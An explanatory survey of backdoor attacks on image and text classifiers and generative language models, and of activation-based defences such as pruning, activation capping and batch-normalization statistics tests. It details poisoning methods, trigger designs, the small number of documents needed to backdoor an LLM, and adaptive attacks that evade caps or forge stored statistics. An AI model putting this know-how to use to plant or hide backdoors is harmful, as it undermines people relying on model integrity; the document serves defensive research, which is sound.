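# Removing backdoors by editing activations: from text classifiers to generative language models

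## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to remove one through a model's activations?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, an odd word, a sentence structure or a writing style. Sleeper agents are language models trained to behave well except in a situation they can detect, and their trigger is a fact about that situation, such as the year. Many writers call a backdoor a Trojan.

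One family of defences corrects a model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer, and leaves the input unchanged. Researchers developed these defences for models that classify images, then adapted them to models that classify text. Any defence that moves activations back to normal relies on assumptions about what is normal, and those assumptions came from classifiers, whereas large language models generate text.

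### How poisoned training examples create a backdoor

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that define its computation, until its labels match those in a set of labelled examples. An attacker who can add training examples can therefore teach the classifier a rule of their choosing. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this with American traffic signs in *BadNets*. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training photographs of stop signs, changed the label of those photographs to "speed limit", and trained a sign detector on both the altered and ordinary pictures. The detector labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector with no backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their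 office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing misses this. A buyer checks a model on held-out pictures, none of those pictures contains the trigger, and the accuracy looks fine.

The same attack works on text. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) attacked BERT, a language model that developers download and fine-tune (train a little further) on their own task. They inserted rare letter strings such as "cf" into half of their training sentences and trained the model to classify those sentences as positive. The backdoor survived later fine-tuning on clean film reviews. The finished classifier gave one scathing sentence about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive, and adding "cf" raised it to 100%. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the trigger flipped every negative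 test sentence to positive, while accuracy on clean sentences was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model.

Experiments on text classifiers tend to use a lot of poisoned data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses the common method of inserting the trigger into 10% of the training samples outside the target label, which is the class the attacker has chosen, and relabeling them to that class. Backdooring a model that generates text takes far less poisoned data.

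### Layers, neurons, tokens and hidden states

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and turns it into a new list:

a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_(i−1) is the previous layer's output, w_i and b_i are weights that stay fixed after training, and φ is a simple non-linear function. Each position in the layer's output list is a neuron, and the number it holds is its activation, which depends on the input. φ is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so activations have a minimum of zero but no maximum. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

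A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then outputs one vector per token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, and each of its coordinates is called a neuron. The small version of BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 240 hidden states.

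A text classifier built on BERT computes its label scores using only the final hidden state of a single special token, which stands for the whole sentence, so it makes one decision per input. A generative model uses the hidden state of the latest token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 decisions, each of which depends on the ones before.

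The definition of a backdoor has to stretch accordingly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, treat the model as a map from a prompt x to a probability distribution over whole output sequences y. The attacker inserts a key k somewhere in the prompt, and the backdoor is the resulting jump in the probability of some class of bad outputs, Y_b:

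Pr(y ∈ Y_b | x with k) ≫ Pr(y ∈ Y_b | x)

Y_b is a set of texts with something in common, such as hostile replies, refusals or programs that contain malicious code, and no single label corresponds to it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor of this kind in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights while training them from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The trained models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

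### What the defender has to work with

The defender is usually someone who receives a finished model. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that this defender has only the model and a small set of clean examples. The defender has no training data, unattacked model for comparison, or description of the trigger, and doesn't know whether an attack took place.

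These restrictions reflect the position of many organisations, which take models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, that concentrated on finished models for this reason.

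The clean set is the defender's only evidence of normal behaviour, and it is small. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) set aside a tenth of the test set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this is 1,000 images, far too few to train a good classifier from scratch. Li and Kim use about 200 clean samples to restore a language model after their repair.

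Researchers disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether a model is poisoned. Wang and colleagues apply their correction anyway and accept some loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 classifiers with no backdoor, the basic version of their method lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 87.5%. Li and colleagues would test the model for a backdoor first and correct it only if the test is positive, because correcting a clean model lowers its accuracy and wastes computation. But if the test misses a backdoor, the backdoor stays in place.

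### Three measures of success

Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten classes, and an attacker has chosen one as the target label. The table gives invented results for 100 clean images and for 100 triggered images whose true class is not the target.

| | Triggered: target label | Triggered: true label | Triggered: some other wrong label | Clean: true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97 | 1 | 2 | 92 |
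| Defence A | 3 | 86 | 11 | 90 |
| Defence B | 3 | 40 | 57 | 90 |

The first column of numbers is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. The second is the source accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label; Wang and colleagues call it PACC, and Li and colleagues call it SIA. The last is the clean accuracy. Both defences cut the ASR from 97% to 3% and lower clean accuracy by the same small amount, but Defence B still gets most triggered images wrong. The two defences would look equal in a paper that reported only ASR and clean accuracy.

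In practice, a defence can block the attacker's label without restoring the correct one. One of the attacks Wang and colleagues tested adds a faint chessboard pattern to the whole image. The fuller version of their defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.3% to 0.45%, but source accuracy reached only 67.4%, so nearly a third of the triggered images received a wrong label that was not the attacker's. This is partly because the defence, when it replaces a flagged image's label, rules out whatever label the original network gave. That removes the attacker's label whether or not the replacement is right.

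The distinction disappears when there are only two labels. A triggered review that isn't classified as "positive" must be classified as "negative", so the source accuracy is 100% minus the ASR. Much of the work on text uses two-label tasks, where a low ASR looks more informative than it would be in tasks with more labels. Even a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. Kurita and colleagues found that such a model misclassified 4.2% of negative sentences containing their trigger words as positive, which is about what ordinary error would produce.

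Two of the three measures apply easily to generated text. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They measured the share of triggered outputs that switched to German (the ASR) and the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English (the clean accuracy). Source accuracy has no direct counterpart, because a prompt has no single correct continuation.

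### Detection, purification and repair

Some detectors judge whether a model contains a backdoor, and others flag individual inputs that probably contain a trigger, so that the operator can refuse them. Neither kind provides the right answer for a triggered input. Knowing that a model has a backdoor also doesn't show which inputs contain the trigger because, as Li and colleagues point out, an image that the model assigns to the target class may contain the trigger or may really belong to that class.

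Purification at run time goes further than refusal: it corrects the computation for one input, aiming to recover the answer the model would have given without the trigger. A comparison reported by Reese and colleagues suggests how much this can improve on refusal. A team at the research institute SRI trained an auxiliary network on the activations of 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned. When the network could only reject suspicious images, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and the poisoned classifiers had 84% accuracy on clean images. When it corrected the activations instead, the attack succeeded 7% of the time and clean accuracy was 96%. A typical defender could not do the same, because they would have no collection of poisoned models to train on.

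Repair changes the model once, before anyone uses it, so that the trigger stops working for every input. In an early example, *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started from the observation that backdoors often use neurons that stay at zero on clean inputs. They ran the clean set through the network, ranked the neurons of one late layer by average activation, and deleted them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy fell too far. In one test model, which identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen, pruning cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0%. They then designed an attack that defeated pruning alone by putting the backdoor in the same neurons that clean inputs use, so they added fine-tuning on clean data. Repair remains unreliable in general. Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved because a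 defender cannot be certain that nothing is left.

Activation clipping, which replaces any activation outside a set bound with the bound itself, falls between repair and run-time purification. The defender computes the bounds once and installs them permanently, but the weights don't change, and which activations are clipped depends on the input.

### Why defenders turned to activations

The obvious way to purify a text input is to delete the trigger. ONION, a well-known defence, does this using perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. A stray "cf" raises a review's perplexity, so ONION removes words one at a time and checks for a sharp drop in the score. According to *Probe before You Talk* (2025), the method assumes that a trigger inserted without regard to context makes the text less fluent.

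Attackers responded with triggers that contain no odd word. HiddenKiller uses a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences in a rare structure, with a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, "The film bored me once the plot stalled" becomes "Once the plot stalled, the film bored me". The trigger is the order of the clauses, so deleting any one word doesn't remove it. Another attack, StyleBkd, rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that StyleBkd has a success rate above 90% and resists ONION.

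In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the gap on short film reviews. With ONION in place, the ASR was 25.8% for rare-word triggers, 93.5% for the syntactic trigger and 90.9% for the Bible style. It was also 94.0% for a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie, even though a defender could remove that trigger by deleting words. ONION therefore also struggles with fluent insertions, which are hard to detect with a perplexity test. Deleting words also reduced accuracy on clean reviews to between 82% and 87%, compared with 90% to 92% for unattacked models.

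Activations offered a way round this. Any trigger must change the model's output, and the input affects the output only through the activations, so even a trigger that leaves no removable trace in the words must leave some trace in the activations. This does not guarantee that a defender can find the trace or undo it. The defences therefore add an empirical premise, which has two parts.

Triggered inputs push some activations outside the range they occupy on clean data. Gu and colleagues saw this in their sign detector, where three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present. *MM-BD* (2022) builds on the observation that a backdoor makes the activations of some neurons in every layer abnormally large. Yi and colleagues found that the trigger in a poisoned BERT shifted the activations of certain neurons and barely changed those of others.

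The second part is that pushing those activations back restores normal behaviour. Li and colleagues give the fullest version of this claim, which is that a triggered image will receive its true label, with no change to the trained weights, if its activations follow the same distribution as those of clean images from its true class. This claim is stronger than the first because it requires the evidence for the true label to survive the trigger's effect and the correction to leave that evidence intact.

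## How does capping activations disable a backdoor in an image classifier?

A cap limits how much any one neuron can add to the score of the attacker's label. Researchers developed caps from pruning, which removes a neuron's contribution entirely.

### From deleting neurons to capping them

Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons with the lowest average activation on clean images. Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases as they deleted neurons. The first neurons deleted respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changes. The next neurons respond only to the trigger, so deleting them weakens the attack while clean accuracy holds. After that, the defender starts deleting neurons that the network uses for clean images, and stops when accuracy falls. In their three test networks, the attack collapsed only after they had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. Stopping once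 clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% disabled the face-recognition backdoor. The attack still succeeded 13% of the time on a network that recognises spoken digits (down from 77%) and 35% of the time on one that recognises traffic signs (down from 98%).

Fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on the traffic-sign network only from 99% to 92%, because the backdoor's neurons stay at zero on clean images, so training on those images doesn't adjust these neurons' weights. Pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered the ASR to 29%.

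Liu and colleagues built an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, trains the remaining ones on poisoned data, and then puts the dormant neurons back as decoys, which the defender deletes first. On the speech network, pruning until the backdoor's success rate fell to the earlier 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%. Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU neuron has no maximum, so a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than on which neurons respond. Deleting such a neuron also removes its contribution to classifying clean inputs.

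In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) recorded activations in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign classifier with and without the trigger. The largest activation differed more than the sum or the Euclidean length of the activations did. They then deleted neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, which they gradually lowered from the clean maximum of about 32. At a threshold of 7, the ASR fell from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced the ASR by another five points and clean accuracy by nearly four.

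Later pruning methods use other signs to identify backdoor neurons. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes one that prunes neurons sensitive to adversarial noise, and another that prunes the neurons whose activation the trigger changes most. A defender without the trigger can't measure that change, so the second method estimates it from the size of each neuron's weights.

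Capping keeps the neuron and removes only its excess: each activation h becomes min{h, z}, where z is the neuron's cap.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's activation is multiplied by 2 and added to the score of the backdoor's target label, and the activation is at most 1 on clean images. On one clean image, the activation is 1 and the true label leads the target label by 6. Adding the trigger raises the activation to 10, which adds 2 × 9 = 18 to the target's score, so the target leads by 12. Capping the activation at 1 prevents this increase, so the true label still leads by 6. Clean images keep the same scores because their activations never exceed the cap.

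Suppose the trigger works through twenty neurons instead. Each has weight 1 and a cap at 1, and the trigger raises each from 0.5 to 0.9. The target gains 20 × 0.4 = 8 and wins by 2. No neuron has reached its cap, so the caps do nothing. Caps below 0.8 would keep the true label ahead here, but they would also change the target's score on every clean image where one of these neurons exceeds its cap.

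### Choosing caps by their size

*MM-BD*, the 2022 paper that noticed abnormally large activations in every layer, introduced a way to find caps called MMBM, for maximum-margin backdoor mitigation. If h_l is the function that layer l computes and z_l is the list of its caps, the capped network is

f̄(x; Z) = h_L(min{h_(L−1)(… min{h_1(x), z_1} …), z_(L−1)})

where Z stands for all the caps together. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations, so one cap serves the whole grid.

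MMBM starts with caps too high to affect anything and lowers them by gradient descent, making repeated small changes that reduce the sum of two terms. The first is the average squared change that the caps cause in the label scores, or logits, on the clean set. The second is λ times the total size of the caps, measured as the Euclidean length of each layer's list. The weight λ rises while the capped network classifies at least 95% of the clean set correctly and falls when it doesn't. *MM-BD* matches the original logits instead of the correct labels because training on labels could raise the correct label's score further, which would add to the overfitting with so few images.

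On CIFAR-10, with 20 clean images per class, MMBM cut the success rate of an attack using a small random patch, in the style of Gu and colleagues, from 99.9% to 1.8%. It barely affected the attack using a faint chessboard pattern, whose success rate went from 99.9% to 99.5%.

### Why a trigger should produce a large signal

Capping should work because a backdoor is a form of overfitting. Birds vary in species, pose and lighting, but the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, and it has to outweigh whatever bird, ship or truck is also in the picture. Training therefore gives the trigger a disproportionate effect.

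A short derivation makes this more exact. Let s be the true class of an image x, t the target label, and δ a trigger that the attacker adds to the image. Suppose the trained network gets every training image right, including the poisoned ones, with the correct label leading by at least τ. Then

f_s(x) − f_t(x) ≥ τ  and  f_t(x + δ) − f_s(x + δ) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities shows that the trigger must raise f_t − f_s by at least 2τ. In a linear model, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, the whole increase comes from the trigger's pixels, so (w_t − w_s) · δ ≥ 2τ. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) extends this to deep networks with a first-order approximation that replaces the fixed weights with the gradient of f_t − f_s at x.

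Wang, Miller and Kesidis assume that the trigger is additive and small, and that the network fits the poisoned images as confidently as the clean ones. To argue for capping as a defence, they also assume that it leaves the logits of clean images roughly unchanged. They conclude only that capping may lower the target class's score enough to restore the true label.

The derivation has two further gaps. First, the same algebra gives the same 2τ for the difference between any ordinary training image of class t and any of class s, so the bound alone doesn't single out a trigger. A trigger is unusual because it changes the logits this much with only a few pixels, which otherwise takes a different image. Second, the derivation concerns logits, so the bound can be met without any single neuron leaving its normal range, as it is by the twenty neurons in the example.

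The evidence for overfitting at the level of the logits is fairly strong. *MM-BD* includes a detector that needs no clean images. For each class, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise that class's logit as far above all the others as possible. It reports a backdoor if one class's lead is abnormally large. On CIFAR-10 networks where the chessboard trigger worked on every class, the detector identified the backdoor and its target class 90% of the time. MMBM, given 20 clean images per class, barely weakened the same attack, so the abnormality that showed in the lead was largely undetectable in individual activations.

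### Choosing caps by the margin they allow

The lead of one class over its closest competitor is its margin. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty on the size of the caps with a penalty on the largest margins that the capped network can produce. Their method, MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), chooses Z to minimise

mean over x and c of [f̄_c(x; Z) − f_c(x)]²
+ λ · mean over c and j of max over x_cj of [f̄_c(x_cj; Z) − max over k ≠ c of f̄_k(x_cj; Z)]

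In the first term, x runs over the clean images and c over the classes. This term keeps the logits on clean images at their original values, as in MMBM. In the second term, x_cj is the jth of several artificial images for class c, each giving that class the largest margin the search can find. The second term covers every class, so the defender doesn't need to know the target label or even whether there is one, but does need a finite list of classes.

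The two sets of unknowns, the artificial images and the caps, pull in opposite directions, so MMAC alternates between them:

1. It holds the caps fixed and, starting from random noise, changes the pixels of each artificial image to increase its class's margin.
2. It holds the images fixed and changes the caps to reduce the whole expression.

The search has many local maxima, and a backdoor may raise several of them, so the companion paper uses 50 artificial images per class on CIFAR-10. The method has to renew these images regularly because an old image may no longer have the largest margin once the caps have changed. The companion paper runs at most 300 rounds. The whole procedure takes about 274 seconds for one network, compared with 25 seconds for MMBM.

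In the example with twenty neurons, an artificial image for the target class would drive all twenty to 1. MMAC would then lower their caps even though each neuron is within its normal range. With caps of 0.7, the trigger adds only 4 to the target's score, and the true label still leads by 2. The same caps lower the target's score by only 0.6 on a clean image where three of the neurons reach 0.9. The method can weaken a trigger spread across many neurons with little effect on clean images, as long as clean images seldom activate all those neurons at once.

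### Using the drop in margin to flag inputs

A defender who has both the original and the capped network can compare them on each input. If they disagree on the label, the input probably contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues go further in MMDF (maximum-margin defense framework), which also catches inputs on which the two networks agree. For an input x to which the original network gives the label c*, it computes

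S = [f_c*(x) − max over k ≠ c* of f_k(x)] − [f̄_c*(x) − max over k ≠ c* of f̄_k(x)]

S is how much margin the label loses when the caps are on. Suppose the caps on the twenty neurons had been 0.85. The trigger would add 7, and the target would still win, but by 1 instead of 2. The network would give the attacker's label with or without the caps, but S would be 1. That stands out if S is close to zero on clean images.

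MMDF fits a normal distribution to the values of S on the clean set and flags an input if its value has a probability below 0.5% under that distribution. Unflagged inputs keep the original network's label, so the errors that capping introduces don't affect most clean images. For a flagged input, the operator can refuse to answer or use the capped network's top label other than c*.

When MMDF flags a clean image that had the right label, that exclusion guarantees the new label is wrong. On networks with no backdoor, clean accuracy averaged 89.0% with MMDF and 91.4% without it. Only flagged images can change their label, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, about five times the nominal rate. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives an imprecise estimate of what is normal.

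### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average results from Wang and colleagues for two of their six attacks. The BadNet trigger is a 3 × 3 patch of random pixels. NAD and I-BAU are fine-tuning methods. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and uses that copy to retrain the original, while I-BAU trains the network to ignore small perturbations that would change its answer. All figures except the number of images are percentages.

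| Defence | Clean images per class | BadNet: ASR | BadNet: source accuracy | BadNet: clean accuracy | Chessboard: ASR | Chessboard: source accuracy | Chessboard: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 91.6 | 99.3 | 0.6 | 91.3 |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 | 86.5 | 10.9 | 91.8 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 90.7 |
| NAD | 200 | 5.5 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 2.9 | 79.9 | 81.3 |
| I-BAU | 100 | 2.5 | 85.5 | 89.7 | 3.2 | 84.6 | 89.6 |
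| MMBM | 50 | 1.5 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 81.8 | 14.2 | 88.5 |
| MMAC | 50 | 2.2 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 26.2 | 52.1 | 87.9 |
| MMDF | 50 | 0.09 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 0.45 | 67.4 | 89.1 |

Against the patch, MMAC cut the ASR from 99.4% to 2.2% using 500 clean images in total. It gave most triggered images their true label and lowered clean accuracy by about three points, but it did no better than the simpler MMBM on this attack. MMAC also cut the ASR to between 1.7% and 4.2% on four other attacks: a patch blended into the image, a slight warping of the whole image, a trigger that a generator designs for each image, and an attack that poisons images without changing their labels.

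The results are weaker against the chessboard attack. MMAC's average ASR of 26.2% has a standard deviation of 36 points, so it nearly removed the backdoor from some networks and hardly weakened it in others. MMDF had the lowest ASR against this attack, but I-BAU restored the true label far more often (84.6% of the time, compared with 67.4%), using twice as many clean images. A defender who cares about correct answers would prefer I-BAU here. I-BAU did worse against the attack that leaves labels unchanged, where its average ASR was 35.6%, compared with 1.7% for MMAC.

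Results on other image datasets follow the same pattern. On German traffic signs, MMAC cut BadNet's attack success rate from 100% to 0.1%, but the chessboard attack still succeeded 19.1% of the time after MMAC and 18.0% after MMDF. When the attacker poisoned images from only one source class of CIFAR-10, the chessboard attack succeeded 58.0% of the time after MMAC and 4.6% after MMDF.

### Why the chessboard pattern gets past the caps

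The chessboard trigger brightens every second pixel by 3 steps out of 255, which is too little to see. It is also hard to clip, and *MM-BD* shows why by comparing two sets of caps for the same network. The usual caps come from clean images, while the second set comes from triggered images labeled with the target class. The second set shows how high each activation must be allowed to go for the trigger to work. Some neurons needed much higher caps in the second set for the BadNet patch, so clean caps cut off that trigger, but the two sets differed far less for the chessboard.

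*MM-BD* hypothesizes that a tiny change to every pixel moves many neurons by a moderate amount each, as in the example with twenty neurons. The comparison of caps supports this, as does Wang and colleagues' plot of the highest activation in each feature map, where the patch greatly inflated some of the values and the chessboard barely raised any.

More clean data makes MMBM more effective against the chessboard attack but doesn't reliably stop it. With 500 images per class instead of 20, the attack's average ASR fell from over 99% to between 53% and 55%, and the results varied widely across networks. A larger clean set gives a better estimate of each neuron's normal range, but a trigger that keeps activations mostly within that range can still activate the backdoor.

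### Attackers who know about the caps

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training, knows the defence and has the defender's clean images. This attacker alternates between computing the caps and fine-tuning the network with a penalty on every activation that exceeds its cap on a triggered image. With a light penalty, MMAC still reduced the ASR to 2.5%. With a penalty twenty times heavier, the ASR after MMAC was 53.1%, but the network's clean accuracy had fallen to 77.8% before any defence was applied, low enough that a buyer might well reject it. MMDF kept the ASR at or below 5.6% throughout.

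These results provide little evidence about other triggers, because the attacker used only the BadNet patch on one type of network. The chessboard trigger already evades caps much of the time, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who combined a diffuse trigger with the penalty would be a harder test.

*MM-BD* describes a different adaptive attacker, who trains the network to keep the target class's maximum margin small. This hides the backdoor from the detector, and the paper's published peer review lists the detector's weakness against such attackers as a concern. MMBM still cut the average ASR of these networks to 2.3%, with clean accuracy at 85.8%. However, an attack that shrinks margins could weaken MMAC more than MMBM, because MMAC searches for large margins.

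### Other activation functions and later uses

Capping from above is enough for ReLU because a ReLU activation can't go below zero. LeakyReLU, a common variant, keeps a fraction of each negative value. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger in these networks produces large negative activations as well as large positive ones, so they gave each neuron a lower bound too. On a network with LeakyReLU, MMAC reduced BadNet's ASR from 99.98% to 4.8% and clean accuracy from 92.0% to 87.2%. Defences for text models need bounds on both sides for the same reason.

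Capping activations can also correct overfitting that was not caused by an attack. Wang, Miller and Kesidis trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the least common. A version of MMAC raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced test data from 73.4% to 81.0%, but only after they replaced the first term of the MMAC objective with one that rewards correct labels. The original MMAC, which is designed to preserve the logits on clean images, lowered accuracy slightly. It depends on those logits being reliable, which is a reasonable assumption for a backdoored network but not for one that is biased on ordinary inputs.

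*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) combines capping with fine-tuning for a defender who has the poisoned training set but no clean one. It selects the 2,500 training images with the lowest loss, treats them as clean, uses them to compute caps with MMBM's objective, and then fine-tunes only the last layer. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned by a BadNet-style patch, the attack success rate fell from 93.8% to 28.1% after capping and to 6.6% after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.3%. Selecting more images eventually made both figures worse, probably because the selection began to include poisoned images.

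Their experiments also tested MMBM independently, and it did much worse than in *MM-BD*. On the same attack, it left an ASR of 28.1%, or 11.3% when only 5% of the training data was poisoned. *MM-BD* used 500 poisoned images for this attack, about 1% of the training set. Heavier poisoning may make a backdoor harder to disable by capping, although the two teams also used different versions of the network.

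In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) study networks whose neurons send either a spike or nothing, so there are no large activations to cap. They instead set upper and lower limits on the weights between certain layers. They report that this reduced the attack success rate of a trigger tailored to each input from 100% to 8.4%, and that adding a detector based on abnormal margins reduced it to 2.8%.

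Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, change the network's weights. They first identify the probable target class, then retrain the network so that clean images of other classes keep that class's logit well below the leading one, and finally prune the features whose connection to the target class changed most. A trigger must then raise the target logit further to change the prediction. Using a clean set of 1% of the data, they reduced the ASR of BadNet on CIFAR-10 from 96.0% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 95.9%. In their comparison, Fine-Pruning reduced the ASR of the same attack to 4.0%, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured 86.5% after Fine-Pruning. Yang and colleagues planted their backdoors in networks that were already trained, which may explain some of the difference, but a difference that large means that rankings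 of these defences depend heavily on how each team sets up the attack and the competing methods.

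## How can stored statistics expose and undo a backdoor, and why do transformers lack them?

Caps have little effect on a trigger that keeps most neurons within their normal range, as the chessboard pattern does. Such a trigger can still change a neuron's average activation. Many image classifiers store each neuron's average from training in their batch normalization layers. A defender can compare these stored averages with averages computed on clean data, and edit them to correct the model.

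### What batch normalization stores

A batch normalization layer rescales each neuron by a stored mean and variance. If z is the neuron's value when it reaches the layer, the output is

BN(z) = γ · (z − m) / √v + β

Here m is the mean, v is the variance, and γ and β are weights learned in training. (Software adds a tiny constant to v to avoid dividing by zero.) During training, the network processes images in small batches. The layer uses the current batch's mean and variance and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses those averages for every input.

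Any poisoned images in the training data therefore contribute to the averages. Suppose a neuron has mean μ and variance σ² on clean images, a share ρ of the training images contain the trigger, and the trigger raises the neuron's average by Δ without changing its spread. The layer will store approximately

m = μ + ρΔ  and  v = σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)Δ²

For example, a neuron might have mean 0 on clean images and mean 4 on triggered ones, with variance 1 on both. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, the layer stores a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 2.44. A defender who runs clean images through the network will measure a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. For a neuron that the trigger doesn't move, Δ is zero and the stored and measured statistics agree.

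### Finding the neurons that a backdoor uses

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues built a test on this mismatch. They ran 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images through a backdoored network and recorded each neuron's value before the activation function. The two sets of images gave nearly the same distribution in a typical neuron but formed two separate humps in a backdoor neuron. *UNIT* (2024) reports a similar gap in neurons it had selected for their role in a backdoor. As a control, it also reports that clean and triggered images gave indistinguishable activations in a network with no backdoor, so the gap comes from the poisoned training and not from the appearance of the trigger.

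The test treats the stored and measured values as two normal distributions and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

D = ln(√v / σ) + [σ² + (μ − m)²] / (2v) − 1/2

D is zero when the means and variances agree, and 0.18 for the example neuron. It would be 0.006 if the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the images, so D shrinks quickly as the amount of poison falls. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues delete every neuron whose D is more than three standard deviations above its layer's average, and they don't retrain the network afterwards.

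This test needs only the finished model and a few clean images. The standard experiments used 500 images, but ten were enough against three of the attacks. The whole procedure took 0.39 seconds.

A second test suits a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. This defender trains a network on the whole set, runs the same images through it, and looks for neurons whose values form two humps. The test measures the shape of a distribution p by its differential entropy:

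h = −∫ p(z) ln p(z) dz

The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. Once every neuron's values have been rescaled to a variance of 1, an unusually low entropy therefore indicates a distribution far from normal. The example neuron, with 10% of its values in a second hump, has an entropy of about 1.26, compared with 1.42 for a normal distribution. As before, the method deletes neurons whose entropy is more than three standard deviations from the layer's average.

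The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent, when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

| Trigger | No defence | Entropy test | Stored-statistics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Patch, with labels left correct | 98.8 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Warping of the whole image | 99.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Second image blended in | 99.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Reflection, as in a window | 98.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
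| Pattern generated for each image | 97.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. Zheng and colleagues write that both tests bring the ASR below 1%. Some of their measured rates are higher, but the results are still strong. The reflection trigger was the hardest to remove. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, its ASR was still 17.1% after the entropy test and 23.8% after the other test, while no other attack exceeded 1.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reflections change a neuron's mean and variance less than other triggers do. They don't report source accuracy.

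Both tests rest on the assumption that the trigger produces a second hump in some neurons and not in others, and Zheng and colleagues say that their methods work only when it holds. The stored-statistics test also relies on the record being honest. An attacker who supplies the model can replace m and v with any values m′ and v′ and compensate in the layer's other two numbers:

γ′ = γ√(v′ / v)  and  β′ = β + γ(m′ − m) / √v

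The layer then still computes the same function, but its stored statistics can match clean data perfectly. Zheng and colleagues evaluate only attackers who poison the data, not those who alter weights directly. The test is therefore much more informative about a careful vendor who trained on a contaminated dataset than about a dishonest vendor.

### Moving triggered activations back

Li and colleagues shift the values of neurons instead of deleting them. They start from the observation that a trigger pushes the activations of different images in a similar direction, so the whole distribution moves. If the activations of every triggered image move by about the same amount, subtracting that amount should undo the trigger's effect.

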